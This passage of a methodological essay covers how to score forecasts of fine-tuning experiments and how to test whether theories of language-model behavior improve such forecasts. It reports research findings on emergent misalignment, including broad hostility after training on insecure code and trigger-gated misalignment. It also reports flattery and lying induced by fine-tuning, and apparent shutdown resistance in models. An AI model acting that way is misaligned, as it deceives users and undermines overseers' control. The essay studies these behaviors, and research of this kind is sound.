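In the flattery experiment, a forecast of "no change" would be 4%, which misses the result by 16 points. If someone had already trained a similar model on flattery and seen a rise of 12 points, assuming the same rise would give a forecast of 16%, which misses by 4. A specialist's best estimate of 12% missed by 8, so it was better than "no change" but worse than the precedent. One precedent may be enough for a baseline, since Chen and colleagues found that most of the benefit of showing forecasters other models' results came from the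 first model.

Teams should report skill scores but not base forecasters' pay on them. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For example, on a single question with a base rate of 30%, the baseline's Brier score is 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. Dividing a forecaster's score by the baseline's therefore makes the same squared error count more than five times as much when the event does not happen. A forecaster who believes the probability is 60% would get the best expected skill score by reporting 22%. This incentive fades as the number of independent questions grows, because the baseline's average score then hardly depends on any one outcome.

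### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which they give 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Brier published an early check of calibration on 85 rain forecasts. When the forecast probability was 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

Calibration is one part of the Brier score. If a forecaster uses a few fixed probabilities, the average score splits exactly into three parts:

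Brier score = f(1 − f) − resolution + miscalibration

Here f is the share of all events that happened. Resolution is the squared difference between the frequency in each of the forecaster's groups and f, averaged over the questions. Miscalibration is the squared difference between the stated probabilities and those frequencies, averaged the same way.

Suppose a specialist answers 100 questions about fine-tuning. Of the 60 events given a 10% chance, 6 happen, and of the 40 given a 50% chance, 14 happen. Overall f is 0.20, so the first term is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. Resolution is 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.015, and miscalibration is 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.009. The score is therefore 0.16 − 0.015 + 0.009 = 0.154. The specialist can tell risky experiments from safe ones but overestimates the risk of the risky ones, and would have scored 0.145 by saying 35% instead of 50%.

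Poor calibration is easy to fix, unlike a lack of resolution. Chen and colleagues gave a language model the same four inputs that their best method fed into a fitted formula. The model ranked the cases almost as well as the formula, but its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that its Brier score was 0.206, worse than it would have been for predicting 25% every time.

Checking calibration takes many questions. If the true frequency in a group is 70%, the standard error of the observed frequency is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), which is 10 points for 20 questions and 5 points for 84. Distinguishing calibrated 70% forecasts from forecasts of events that happen 60% of the time therefore takes more than 80 questions in one group and over 400 across five groups, which is too many for a laboratory that runs 20 experiments a year.

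Checking calibration takes fewer questions with ranges, because every 80% range tests the same 80% success rate. If a calibrated forecaster gives 20 ranges, 16 of them should contain the result, give or take 2, and someone with only 9 is clearly overconfident. The 80% ranges that Ning and colleagues collected contained between 46% and 54% of results, depending on what the forecaster had read. Even if the 144 cases gave only as much information as 24 independent ones, the standard error would be 8 points, so chance does not explain the shortfall.

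### What one result says about a forecaster

The flattery result is good evidence that the rise surprised the specialist who said 5%, but it gives little reason to prefer the one who said 60% next time. Events with a 5% chance do happen, and the second specialist may say 60% about every fine-tuning experiment. On a long series of questions like Chen and colleagues', where 22% of the answers are yes, a person who always says 60% would score 0.32 (lower is better) and a person who always says 5% would score 0.20.

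Even over 100 questions, a worse forecaster can score better by luck. MacKay imagines a forecaster who knows the true odds of every event, all of them near 50%, and a rival who is off by 10 points each time. The rival still has a 16% chance of a better average Brier score after 100 questions, and about 2% after 400. Nobody knows the true odds when comparing real forecasters, but if their forecasts typically differ by d, the standard deviation of the difference between their average Brier scores is at most d/√N over N independent questions. With a typical difference of 0.1 and 100 questions, a lead of less than 0.02, or two standard deviations, could easily be luck. MacKay won a forecasting tournament on the 2010 World Cup by 0.002 over 64 matches.

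The forecaster with the best score in a large group may not be the most accurate. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate one never won. The most accurate contestants give nearly the same answers, so their scores are close together. Less accurate contestants' scores vary more, and a few score higher because their errors happen to be in the direction of what occurred.

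The simulation assumes that contestants err independently, which Aldous calls unrealistic because people who read the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. The effect also weakens when even the best contestants are some way from the true odds, as they surely are when predicting the results of fine-tuning. The better of two forecasters usually gets the better score. Over 100 questions, someone with a typical error of 10 points has a 92% chance of beating someone with a typical error of 20. A laboratory that keeps scores can therefore learn which forecasters are worst and drop them, but coming first is weak evidence of being the best.

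### Many questions about one experiment

A team that collects 100 questions by asking a dozen about each experiment may have far fewer than 100 independent ones. The flattery survey, for example, could ask about rises of 5, 10, 20 and 40 points for each of versions A, B and C. If flattery training makes a model agree with everything, most of the answers will be yes, and a forecaster who didn't expect that will get most of them wrong. If the errors on n questions have a pairwise correlation of r, the questions carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 12 questions are equivalent to fewer than 2 independent ones.

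In one part of their study, Chen and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with the untrained model in 1,500 simulated conversations, 100 for each of 15 behaviors. Treating conversations about the same behavior as related made the error margins 2.6 to 3.3 times wider, about as wide as they would be with only 140 to 220 independent conversations. Every difference from the untrained model was then compatible with zero.

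They did not make this correction for their forecast scores, whose error margins treat 426 test cases as independent although the cases come from 27 fine-tuned models and nine datasets. Their best method had a 0.80 chance of giving a higher probability to a case where the behavior rose than to one where it did not, and the stated margin implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.85. When they repeated the exercise with 200 random choices of test models and datasets, that chance ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. The method is still clearly better than chance, but how much better depends on which datasets are tested.

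The remedy is to average each forecaster's scores within an experiment and count each experiment as one observation. Ning and colleagues do this with their 24 datasets. To estimate the margin of error, they repeatedly draw datasets at random, with replacement, and measure how much the average varies. Asking a dozen questions per experiment is still useful because the answers show what the forecaster got wrong, but 12 questions on each of 20 experiments give only 20 observations.

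### A wrong forecast or a bad experiment

A forecast can miss because of an error in the forecast or in the measurement. Sampling noise is the simplest source of measurement error. If version A had endorsed 72 claims, the threshold question would still have resolved as yes, but a repeat with new messages would fall below 70 almost four times in ten. With 100 endorsements, that would practically never happen. Chen and colleagues estimated the same risk by simulating repeats of their tests. About 2% of all their outcomes would have flipped, compared with 32% among the four with the smallest rises that looked real. A team can publish this flip probability next to each resolved question so that readers can discount scores that depend on a close result.

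Noise in the measured outcome also changes which forecasts score well. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) notes that it can put forecasts in the wrong order, and *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) that it generally favors more spread-out forecasts. Suppose the trained model's true rate is 20%. Someone who knows it to within a point and gives a range of 19 to 21 will average an interval score of about 8.5 over repeated measurements. A range of 18 to 22 does better, averaging 6.4. The 2024 book corrects for this by adding the known noise to each forecast before scoring it. The flattery team doesn't need this correction because it asked for a range for the measured result and told forecasters how many answers there would be.

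A faulty judge model is harder to spot, because its errors can go in one direction. Suppose a person grades a sample of the answers by hand and finds that the judge misses 20% of real endorsements and wrongly flags 2% of the other answers. A measured rate of 20% after training corresponds to a true rate of about 23%, and the measured 4% before training to under 3%. The true rise is therefore about 20 points, not the measured 16. If a specialist had predicted a 20-point rise, the uncorrected measurement would make that forecast look 4 points too high, even though it was about right.

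Other faults show up only if the team has planned checks for them.

| Check | What to expect | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New shop messages from customers | The model flatters them | The training did not take hold |
| Control model | The rate stays near 4% | Any fine-tuning raises the rate, or the judge is unreliable |
| A model trained to endorse false claims outright | A very high rate | The messages or the judge miss the behavior |
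| Neutral questions about the same claims | The model still rejects them | The model has lost knowledge |

The model trained to endorse false claims is a positive control, a case where the team already knows there is an effect to find. It matters most when the result is null, because without it a rate of 5% could mean either that flattery does not spread or that the test cannot detect it. Ning and colleagues used the same idea when they gave a forecaster a true note about a hidden mechanism. The forecaster's average error fell from 6.4 to 3.8 points, so their method could detect the effect of a useful hint.

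When a check fails, the team has to decide whether the forecasts still count. If somebody uploaded the wrong training file, the experiment people forecast never took place, and the team should void the questions and run the planned experiment. If the training ran at the planned settings but did not have the intended effect, the forecasts should stand. A specialist who gave 5% because 2,000 replies seemed too few to change the model deserves credit for being right.

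The preregistered plan should list the faults that void a question, and the team should check every experiment for all of them. If the team looks for errors only after surprising results, it will void the questions on which its forecasters did worst.

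## Measuring what a psychological theory adds to forecasts

A score measures how accurate a forecast was but not what made it accurate. Suppose a specialist who holds the persona selection model had correctly forecast that version C of the flattery training, whose prompts openly asked for flattery, would raise the rate of endorsed claims much less than version A. She may have derived this from the theory, or she may have remembered the published finding that training a model on openly requested insecure code does not make it broadly misaligned. Anyone who knew that finding could have made the same forecast without a theory.

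To measure what a theory adds to forecasts, a team needs to know what similar forecasters would have predicted without it. Predictive credit, a term from Ning and colleagues, is the reduction in forecast error that comes from giving a forecaster an explanation. A theory can account for every known result and still have no predictive credit, if people who have read it predict the next experiment no better than people who haven't.

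### Predicted beforehand or explained afterwards

The persona selection model draws on simulator theory, which dates from 2022. According to simulator theory, a model trained only to predict text learns to simulate whatever produced that text, including its writers and the characters they wrote about. Supporters of the two theories cite many of the same experiments, and most of their explanations came after the results.

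| Result | When the explanation appeared | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training on insecure code makes a model broadly hostile (2025) | Simulator theory is older, but its supporters applied it to this case afterwards | Explained afterwards |
| Training on outdated bird names makes a model answer as if it were the 19th century (2025) | Afterwards | Explained afterwards, though the opposite result would have been hard to explain |
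| Adding descriptions of good or bad AIs to the pretraining text makes the finished assistant behave better or worse (2026) | Marks and colleagues had drafted their post before the paper came out | Possibly predicted, but without a public record |
| Models represent emotions before anyone trains them as assistants (March 2026) | The month before | Expected under the theory and under its rivals |
| Training a model to deny having a system prompt makes it lie more | February 2026 | Open prediction |

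The third row shows how easily a prediction can go unrecorded. The post on the persona selection model recommends adding stories about admirable AIs to the training text. After a reader pointed out a recent paper with supporting results, one of the post's writers added it and explained that the original draft was finished before the paper appeared. If that draft already contained the recommendation, a dated copy would have allowed the paper's results to count as a successful forecast.

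*Whether, Not Which* (2026), the source of the result in the fourth row, found that a simple classifier could detect emotion from models' internal activity equally well before and after their training as assistants. The paper calls this "precisely PSM's prediction" (PSM is the persona selection model). The timing is right, but anyone who thinks that models learn about emotions from human writing would also have expected this result, so it does little to distinguish the theory from its rivals.

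Supporters of simulator theory make a stronger claim, that emergent misalignment was easy to predict from it. Their best evidence is a passage that one of them posted in January 2024, a year before the discovery. The writer warned that a model has already learned deceit, flattery and other bad habits from human text, and that reinforcement learning (training by reward) will bring out any habit that raises the score. The passage did forecast flattering chatbots, but it did not mention a flaw in one narrow task spreading to unrelated conversations, or how often that would happen. Supporters also concede that nobody working from the theory ran the experiment first.

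They have since argued that if code always contains a security hole and never any other mistake, this suggests sabotage, while bad medical advice could come from malice or from overconfident incompetence. Training on the two should therefore produce different mixtures of bad behavior. OpenAI researchers had already reported such a difference in 2025, so this is another explanation after the fact, but it is specific enough to yield forecasts for the next dataset.

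### The argument over emergent misalignment

In the comments on the persona selection model, one reader objected that its supporters could have explained most of the evidence equally plausibly if it had come out the other way. Most people who write insecure code mean well, so the theory would also have fitted a model that stayed friendly after training on such code. One of the post's writers replied that the training examples do not look like honest mistakes. In about a sixth of them, by the writer's estimate, the added code gives everyone full access to a file without the user asking for it. The writer would not have treated a friendly model as strong evidence against the theory, but thought it would be "insane" to treat it as evidence in favor.

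That position is coherent, although it may look like an attempt to have it both ways. Suppose supporters of the theory had given emergent misalignment a 30% chance and everyone else had given it 1%. Finding it would then be 30 times as probable if the theory is true as if it is false. Not finding it would be 0.70/0.99, or about 0.7 times as probable, which is only weak evidence against the theory. A bold forecast can therefore strongly support a theory if it comes true and count only slightly against it if it fails. But supporters can claim that support only if they wrote down the 30% before the experiment, and nobody did.

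The writer also said that emergent misalignment was part of why they came to believe the persona view. This is a good answer to the suspicion that they went looking for convenient evidence, but it also means that the result cannot independently test the belief. The reader's request for "surprising forward predictions" has still not been met, and Marks and colleagues list "articulating and testing empirical predictions" of the theory as future work.

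### Deriving answers that differ from a rival's

To test a psychological theory, the team first collects forecasts for each planned experiment from people who hold the theory and from people who hold a rival one. The team then drops any question on which the two groups agree.

Questions on which the two sides disagree are surprisingly hard to find. Marks and colleagues describe several rivals to the view that the Assistant's character explains everything. In one, the underlying model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. In another, the model has no goals and merely runs the Assistant, as an operating system runs a program. The "router" view falls between these two and holds that training builds a simple mechanism that picks which character to play.

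In one experiment, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin flip. Heads meant a harmless dice problem and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. They show that supporters of very different views can each explain this result.

An appendix to the same post contains a better candidate. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer knowledgeably about everything except the 2024 Olympics, which it must deny knowing about. The model might learn to play a character who knows about them and lies, which should make it more willing to lie about other things. Or it might learn to switch, whenever the 2024 Olympics come up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who is therefore not lying. In that case, it should stay honest on other topics, but once the Olympics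 have come up it should also claim not to know about events in 2022. A team can measure both effects and ask supporters of each hypothesis for numerical predictions beforehand.

One such experiment gives only a question or two, and a test needs many. *Story Imprinting* (2026) suggests a way to produce more. Its researchers trained models on stories in which characters respond differently to the same cue, such as a sentence forbidding the Assistant to recommend something. The Assistant took on the behavior of the character it resembled more. Each new pair of characters therefore gives a new question about which one the model will copy. Someone who accepts the persona selection model would predict the character more like the Assistant, while a skeptic might predict whichever character appears more often in the stories.

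### The groups and the gain

Once the questions are fixed, the team randomly assigns forecasters to three groups. The first reads only the description of each experiment. The second also reads a statement of the theory. The third reads the descriptions and an unrelated text as long as the theory statement, such as an account of how data centers cool their chips. The third group is included because reading several pages may make people more careful or more confident, whatever the pages contain.

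The gain from a theory is the mean error of forecasts made without it minus the mean error of forecasts made with it, so a positive gain means the theory helped. The error can be the Brier score for probabilities, or the distance between the estimate and the result for estimates.

For a theory of model behavior, a fourth group is probably worth the trouble. The post on the persona selection model describes emergent misalignment, the bird names and a dozen other findings. Someone who reads it learns that narrow training often has broad effects, and could forecast better from that alone. The fourth group therefore reads the same findings without the theory. Invented scores show why this matters:

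| What forecasters read | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| The setup alone | 0.210 |
| The setup and an unrelated text | 0.205 |
| The setup and the known findings | 0.180 |
| The setup and the theory, with the same findings | 0.175 |

The theory itself adds 0.005. It appears to bring a gain of 0.035 over the setup alone, or 0.030 over the unrelated text, but nearly all of that gain comes from the findings.

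The team also has to decide in advance whether to score individuals or each group's average forecast, because the two can give different results. Suppose people without the theory have a mean score of 0.210, where lower is better, and their forecasts have a variance of 0.05. Their average forecast then scores 0.210 minus 0.05, or 0.160. If people with the theory have a mean score of 0.175 and a variance of 0.01, their average forecast scores 0.165. In this example the theory improves individual scores on average but makes the group's forecast slightly worse, because it makes people err in the same direction.

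Researchers have used with-and-without comparisons to test language models' explanations of their own answers, rather than general theories. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Asking people whether a theory helped them would therefore mainly measure their confidence.

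*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports larger gains when language models did the predicting. Without an explanation, all five models predicted too often that changing the question would change the answer, and the explanation roughly halved that error. The weaker models gained 11 to 12 percentage points in accuracy. The stronger ones gained about 5, because they already did well without an explanation. A theory may likewise improve experts' predictions less than beginners'.

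Researchers also need to compare a theory's forecasts with those of methods that offer no explanation. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), researchers trained a forecaster on the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. The forecaster predicted the model's later behavior better than a leading language model that only read the same reasoning.

### The Predictive Credit study

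Ning and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this kind. They planned 336 experiments, each a single change to how a conventional machine learning model is trained, such as stronger regularization (a penalty that keeps a model simple). Artificial data was used in 120 experiments, laboratory tests on molecules in 72, and 24 public datasets in the other 144. The forecaster, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had to predict how much each change would help or hurt the trained model's performance on new data.

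Before the outcomes were known, DeepSeek's model also explained why each change should work. In part of the study, it wrote the explanation on a card with six fields: the direction of the effect, its size, something to measure along the way, the conditions under which the change should help, a result that would refute the explanation, and a prediction for a different change.

The forecaster was then given each experiment in three contexts: the description alone, the description with the explanation written for that experiment (the matched explanation), and the description with an explanation written for another experiment (the donor explanation). It forecast each experiment twice in each context, in separate runs, giving a best estimate and an 80% range each time.

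Two differences in forecast error measure what the explanation adds. The first is the error with the description alone minus the error with the matched explanation, which shows whether the explanation helps at all. The second is the error with a donor explanation from another experiment minus the error with the matched one, which shows whether it matters that the explanation belongs to this experiment. In both cases, a positive difference means that forecasts were more accurate with the matched explanation.

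On the molecule data, the explanations made the forecaster more consistent. The gap between its two forecasts of the same experiment fell by 64.5% with the matched explanation and by 59.1% with the donor's. Accuracy barely changed, with an average error of 0.02056 with the description, 0.02041 with the matched explanation and 0.02023 with the donor's. When Ning and colleagues repeated the test with a lighter DeepSeek model, the forecasts again agreed more closely, but the average error rose from 0.01823 to 0.02020.

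The explanations may have increased agreement simply because a number on the card pulled both forecasts toward the same value, whether or not that value was right. The agreement alone is therefore weak evidence that the explanations taught the forecaster anything. On the 24 public datasets, adding explanations did not increase agreement between forecasts.

The study on artificial data gave the most encouraging result. On one measure, the average error was 0.1905 with the matched explanation, 0.2268 with the description and 0.2413 with the donor's explanation. The matched explanation's advantage was statistically significant over the donor's explanation but not over the description. The forecast ranges on this measure became more than nine times as wide and still contained only about half the outcomes, so the interval score got much worse. Under the rules Ning and colleagues fixed in advance,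 this study was inconclusive and the other two did not meet their criteria.

The forecaster could use accurate information, such as the true note about a hidden mechanism mentioned earlier. In those 40 tasks, the planned change was to add squared terms to the model's inputs, which helps a great deal if the underlying relationship is curved and hurts slightly if it is straight. The note described the shape of the relationship. A false note raised the average error from 6.4 percentage points with the description alone to 8.2. The true note improved accuracy but made repeated forecasts agree less with one another.

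### What carries over to theories of model behavior

The five checks that Ning and colleagues applied are useful for any theory, although each needs some translation.

| Check | What it asks, and what Ning and colleagues found | For a theory of model behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Does the explanation contain testable predictions? On artificial data, 59 of 60 did so fully when the card asked for them, and 0 of 60 without it | Give theory holders a form with required fields |
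| Delivery | Did the content reach the forecaster? On the public datasets, only 66 of 144 cards had any content | Quiz forecasters on the text |
| Value | Does it beat the description and simple baselines? Not confirmed | Compare with the setup alone, "no change" and the base rate |
| Alignment | Does it beat an explanation from another experiment? Not confirmed overall | Compare with the unrelated text and the known findings |
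| Sensitivity | Does the forecaster improve when given information known to help? Yes | Give one group a true hint from a finished experiment |

In the commitment check on artificial data, 109 of the 111 explanations that stated a direction predicted that the change would help. They were right 65 times, and always predicting that it would help would have been right one fewer time. Theory holders who always expect the effects of training on a flaw to spread would produce a similar result, so the team needs some experiments in which they expect no spread.

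The negative findings apply less well to psychological theories. DeepSeek's model wrote the explanations and, in the main study, also made the forecasts, so it probably learned little from them that it could not have worked out anyway. The true note helped because it contained a fact the forecaster lacked, and a psychological theory that people have refined over several years might contain such facts. For the molecule data and the public datasets, the donor explanations were also very close to the matched ones. They concerned the same change to the same task and differed only in the random seed, so the matched explanations could hardly show an advantage.

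The study's conclusions about real data rest on only 12 laboratory tests and 24 datasets, so it could have missed a modest gain.

### How many questions a test needs

For each question, the team subtracts the error of the theory group from the error of the comparison group. If these differences have a standard deviation of s, and the team wants to detect a true gain of g, it needs about

N = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / g)²

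independent questions. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance test, and the 0.84 from requiring 80% power, which means that the test will detect a gain of that size four times out of five. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and a gain of 0.03 in the Brier score, this is (2.8 × 0.2 / 0.03)² ≈ 350.

| True gain in Brier score | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 30 |
| 0.05 | about 125 |
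| 0.03 | about 350 |
| 0.02 | about 785 |

A gain of 0.03 is ambitious. If a theory moves a forecast by d to exactly the right probability, the expected gain is d². A theory that corrected every forecast by 20 percentage points would therefore gain 0.04. The best method that Chen and colleagues found for forecasting the effects of fine-tuning beat the base rate of each behavior by only 0.019.

A laboratory that runs 20 experiments a year would need more than 17 years to collect 350 independent questions at one per experiment. Even with a dozen questions per experiment, it would need about 190 experiments if the differences within an experiment have a correlation of 0.5. Recruiting more forecasters does not help much, because most of the noise comes from which events happen to occur. With 20 independent questions, the laboratory could reliably detect only a gain of 0.125 or more, which is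 half the error of someone who always says 50%.

A practical test uses questions on which the theories disagree sharply. Suppose supporters of the persona selection model give an outcome 80%, their rivals give it 20%, and the true probability is 80%. The expected difference in Brier score is then 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.48, and about 14 independent questions are enough to detect it. This test shows which side forecasts better, but finding out whether reading the theory would help anyone else still takes the larger randomized test. A laboratory can run the smaller test first and go on to the larger one only if the theory's supporters forecast better.

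### Flexible theories

A theory that can accommodate any result does not help forecasters. Marks and colleagues allow that the language model may play its character poorly, and they state that the persona selection model does not claim that the Assistant is a single consistent character or that the language model always stays in character. These qualifications are reasonable, but each can also be used to excuse a failed forecast. The theory's proponents can prevent this by saying before the experiment which qualifications they expect to apply and lowering their probabilities accordingly.

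A team can also measure a theory's flexibility directly. It can ask several people who hold the theory to derive a forecast separately. If their forecasts differ as much as those of people who have never read the theory, the theory has no definite implication for that question. The team can also ask them to use the theory to explain both possible outcomes in advance, and have outsiders rate the explanations. If the explanations are equally convincing, the question does not test the theory.

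Flexibility about which models a theory covers is harder to handle. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* acknowledges the success of persona selection but calls persona theory an incomplete model of current and future AI behavior. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the theory will hold as companies train models more heavily by reinforcement learning. Both sides could record which models they expect the theory to fail on and what the failure would look like. Otherwise critics will be able to count every failure on a newer model as confirmation of their view, and supporters will be able to say that they had warned of it.

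### Skilled users and a control group that already knows the theory

Marks and colleagues write that they have found the persona selection model useful for several years, and that it did not seem to become less predictive during 2025. They work at Anthropic and have seen many models misbehave. People with that much experience might forecast well with almost any theory, and credit the theory for what they know from practice.

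Randomly assigning readers to groups solves this problem because skilled people end up in every group. This doesn't work for a contest between holders of rival theories, who chose their own sides. A partial fix is to ask each holder for two forecasts, one that follows strictly from the theory and one that is their own best guess. If the best guesses are consistently more accurate, the extra accuracy comes from the holder's judgment and not from the theory.

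The opposite problem arises when the comparison group already uses the theory. Many language model researchers have read about simulators or personas, or picked up the ideas from colleagues. If they forecast equally well with and without the text, the theory may be useless, or they may already have been using it. Asking about familiarity after the forecasts, and analyzing people new to the theory separately, gives some indication of which is true. But those people will often be new to the field as well, and a theory may help only those who know enough to apply it. Testing a recent, specific claim, such as the one about denying a system prompt, avoids much of this problem because fewer people already know the claim.

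### Results with more than one reading

Even a perfect forecast earns a theory little credit if the same result would have occurred for another reason. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined how far this applies to research on misaligned models. They graded the same answers from fine-tuned models repeatedly, changing the judge model and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted. The rate of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A proponent of the theory who forecast 5% and a skeptic who forecast 12% could each have found a grading method that supported their forecast.

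Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned a small open model on harmless but odd material. After training on unpopular tastes in art and design, 5.88% of its coherent answers were misaligned, and after training on toilet humor, 4.52% were. They treat these rates as a baseline for how much misalignment unusual training data can cause by weakening a model's safety training. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* also mentions the effect of unpopular tastes, but attributes it to how models represent personas.

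The two readings lead to different forecasts for a further experiment. If unusual data merely weakens the safety training, equally unusual datasets should do about equal damage, whatever sort of person would enjoy them. If the model is taking on a character, the damage should depend on that character, so training on the tastes of cheerful eccentrics should do less harm than training on the tastes of people who enjoy giving offense. A team could write the two datasets, check that they are equally unusual, and ask supporters of each reading for numerical forecasts.

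Gupta and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in tests of whether models resist being shut down. Researchers had interpreted the resistance as possible self-preservation, but later work traced much of it to unclear instructions and the incentive to finish a task. A forecast that a model would resist could therefore have come true for reasons unrelated to a wish to survive.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) lists every alternative explanation that applies to a claim and marks each one as excluded, untested or supported, where "supported" means that the data favor the alternative. A team testing a theory can draw up the same list before the experiment and give full credit only for questions where it excluded the alternatives. In the flattery experiment, the neutral questions and the control model can exclude two alternatives, but neither can show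 whether version A has become a flatterer or has merely learned to agree with whatever the user just wrote. The team would have to mark that alternative "untested" until it ran a further experiment, perhaps one in which the user asks the model to disagree.

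## What happened when researchers predicted results first

One team used a system much simpler than a chatbot to test a theory of what a trained system will pursue, and collected forecasts while doing so.

### The maze questionnaire

In 2023 Alex Turner, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer studied a neural network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes. Another group had trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the mouse reached a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five-square region at the top right of the maze. A network that had learned to seek cheese would have earned nearly the same reward as one that had learned to head for the corner, and the two would behave differently only when the cheese was elsewhere.

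The team worked from shard theory, the idea that a trained agent ends up with several goals, each active in certain situations, rather than one fixed objective. If the theory is right, an observer should be able to predict those goals from the situations in which the agent received rewards.

Each team member wrote down predictions during the first phase of experiments. Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, said they did this to reduce "self-delusion from hindsight bias" and to show them when a result surprised them. After that phase, but before publishing the results, the team asked readers of the forum LessWrong to copy a list of questions into a comment and answer them before reading other people's answers.

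Readers learned how the network was built and trained, where the mouse started, and how large the mazes were (from 3×3 to 25×25 squares). They also saw videos of the mouse in mazes like those it had trained on. They did not learn how it behaved with the cheese elsewhere, since that was the first thing the team asked them to predict, in their own words. Most of the other questions asked for probabilities, for example:

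- that a simple classifier reading the network's activity about halfway through could recover the cheese's position with more than 70% accuracy;
- that the team could edit the network's activity so that the mouse reached the cheese 50%, 70%, 90% or 99% less often, without cutting its visits to the corner by more than a quarter;
- that the network has a single objective it plans for, several goals that depend on the situation, or something weirder than either (three probabilities that had to add up to 1);
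- that the team would conclude that the network combines at least two policies, one roughly pursuing cheese and the other the corner.

The questionnaire asked for 45 probabilities, including those in an appendix on which features of a maze lead the mouse to the cheese. All of them were about one network, so they amount to far fewer than 45 independent questions.

The question about several policies matters most for shard theory and is also the hardest to score. The team's own conclusion decides the answer, and the team favored the theory. A skeptic's prediction would have been more informative with an outside judge or a stated measurement of what counts as two policies. Turner also promised respect to anyone who answered, even wrongly, which, like a flat payment, rewards taking part rather than accuracy.

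Turner later wrote that the team had looked for shards and, in Turner's view, found them. One piece of evidence was that altering channel 55 of the network affected the mouse differently from altering channel 42. When a reader who knew something of shard theory said that its connection to the work was hard to see, Turner replied with a list of the theory's claims.

Turner would not have tried the project without shard theory, which also seemed to have led the team to the facts more quickly. But Turner had not yet done "deep credit assignment" and expected the amount of credit the theory deserved to depend on the predictions and reasoning recorded in advance. Turner's account is good evidence that shard theory helped someone choose experiments. To show that the theory also predicts results, the team would have to compare its recorded probabilities with those of readers who did not hold the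 theory.

### The survey on emergent misalignment

The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment also had their results before they asked anyone else to predict them. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 commentary that collects posts by the researchers and their critics, includes team member Jan Betley's account of the discovery. For an earlier project, the team had fine-tuned models on insecure code to test whether models can describe behavior they have learned, and the models did this fairly well. When the team also asked them how aligned they were with human values, they gave themselves much lower scores than before the fine-tuning. The researchers then checked whether the low scores were accurate too, and they were.

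Some later accounts, such as Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), wrongly say that the researchers surveyed experts before running the experiments. According to Owain Evans, another of the researchers, the survey took place before they published, and the respondents did not know the results. The mistake is easy to make because people often call the survey "preregistered", a term that suggests a plan filed before an experiment. Here the term could apply only to the survey, since the models already existed.

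Whether the survey came before or after the experiment makes no difference to the claim that outsiders did not expect the result, as with Milgram's students. It does affect what the survey can show about the researchers, and neither Betley nor Evans mentions the team recording forecasts of its own. The team found the effect by following up an odd answer from a model, so respondents without that clue faced a harder question.

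The survey used the mixed-list format, and respondents judged how surprising each result on a long list would be. Evans reported that respondents found the real results "highly surprising", especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. In a 2026 interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Evans called it a "little survey" and said that people had not expected the result.

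Surprise ratings are not probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score from this survey. The ratings are useful mainly for comparing the real results with the invented ones. If respondents rated the real results 4.3 out of 5 for surprise and the invented ones 4.2, they would have found the whole list strange. If they rated the invented ones 2, the researchers would have a strong case that the real results were surprising. Anyone who repeats the survey should report this difference first.

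A long list has another advantage, because the discovery was a pattern of results rather than a single one. When a critic called the headline result unsurprising, Evans replied that a good theory would have to explain most of the paper's findings. The researchers had varied the experiment in several ways:

| Variation | Result |
|---|---|
| The same kind of code without the security holes | No misalignment |
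| Insecure code that the user requested for a computer security class | The misalignment mostly disappeared |
| Insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger | Misalignment only when the trigger was present |
| Lists of numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911 | Some misalignment |
| Insecure code, but weaker models | Much less misalignment |

Someone who predicted only that the model would turn bad would have been right about the main result but could still have been wrong about the class exercise or the weaker models. Predicting every row correctly would have shown a much better understanding. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted this kind of generalization, which contradicts what supporters of simulator theory say.

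After publication, many people said they had expected the result, and Evans could answer them with the survey. The commentary discusses a few of these claims. Colin Fraser wrote that he had predicted the result and was still surprised by it. He had earlier predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would affect others unpredictably, which was correct but consistent with nearly any outcome. Another commenter, Teortaxes, said he would have expected a general loss of ability and some bad behavior close to the training task, such as offering to hack a server when asked to analyze its code. That is specific enough to score and would have been a good rival forecast if he had posted it beforehand.

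Ed Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned nine open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. All nine became misaligned, whichever dataset they were trained on. The most misaligned model gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time, compared with 6% for the open model most affected by the insecure code. The researchers took the survey as a sign of an "alarming gap" in the field's understanding.

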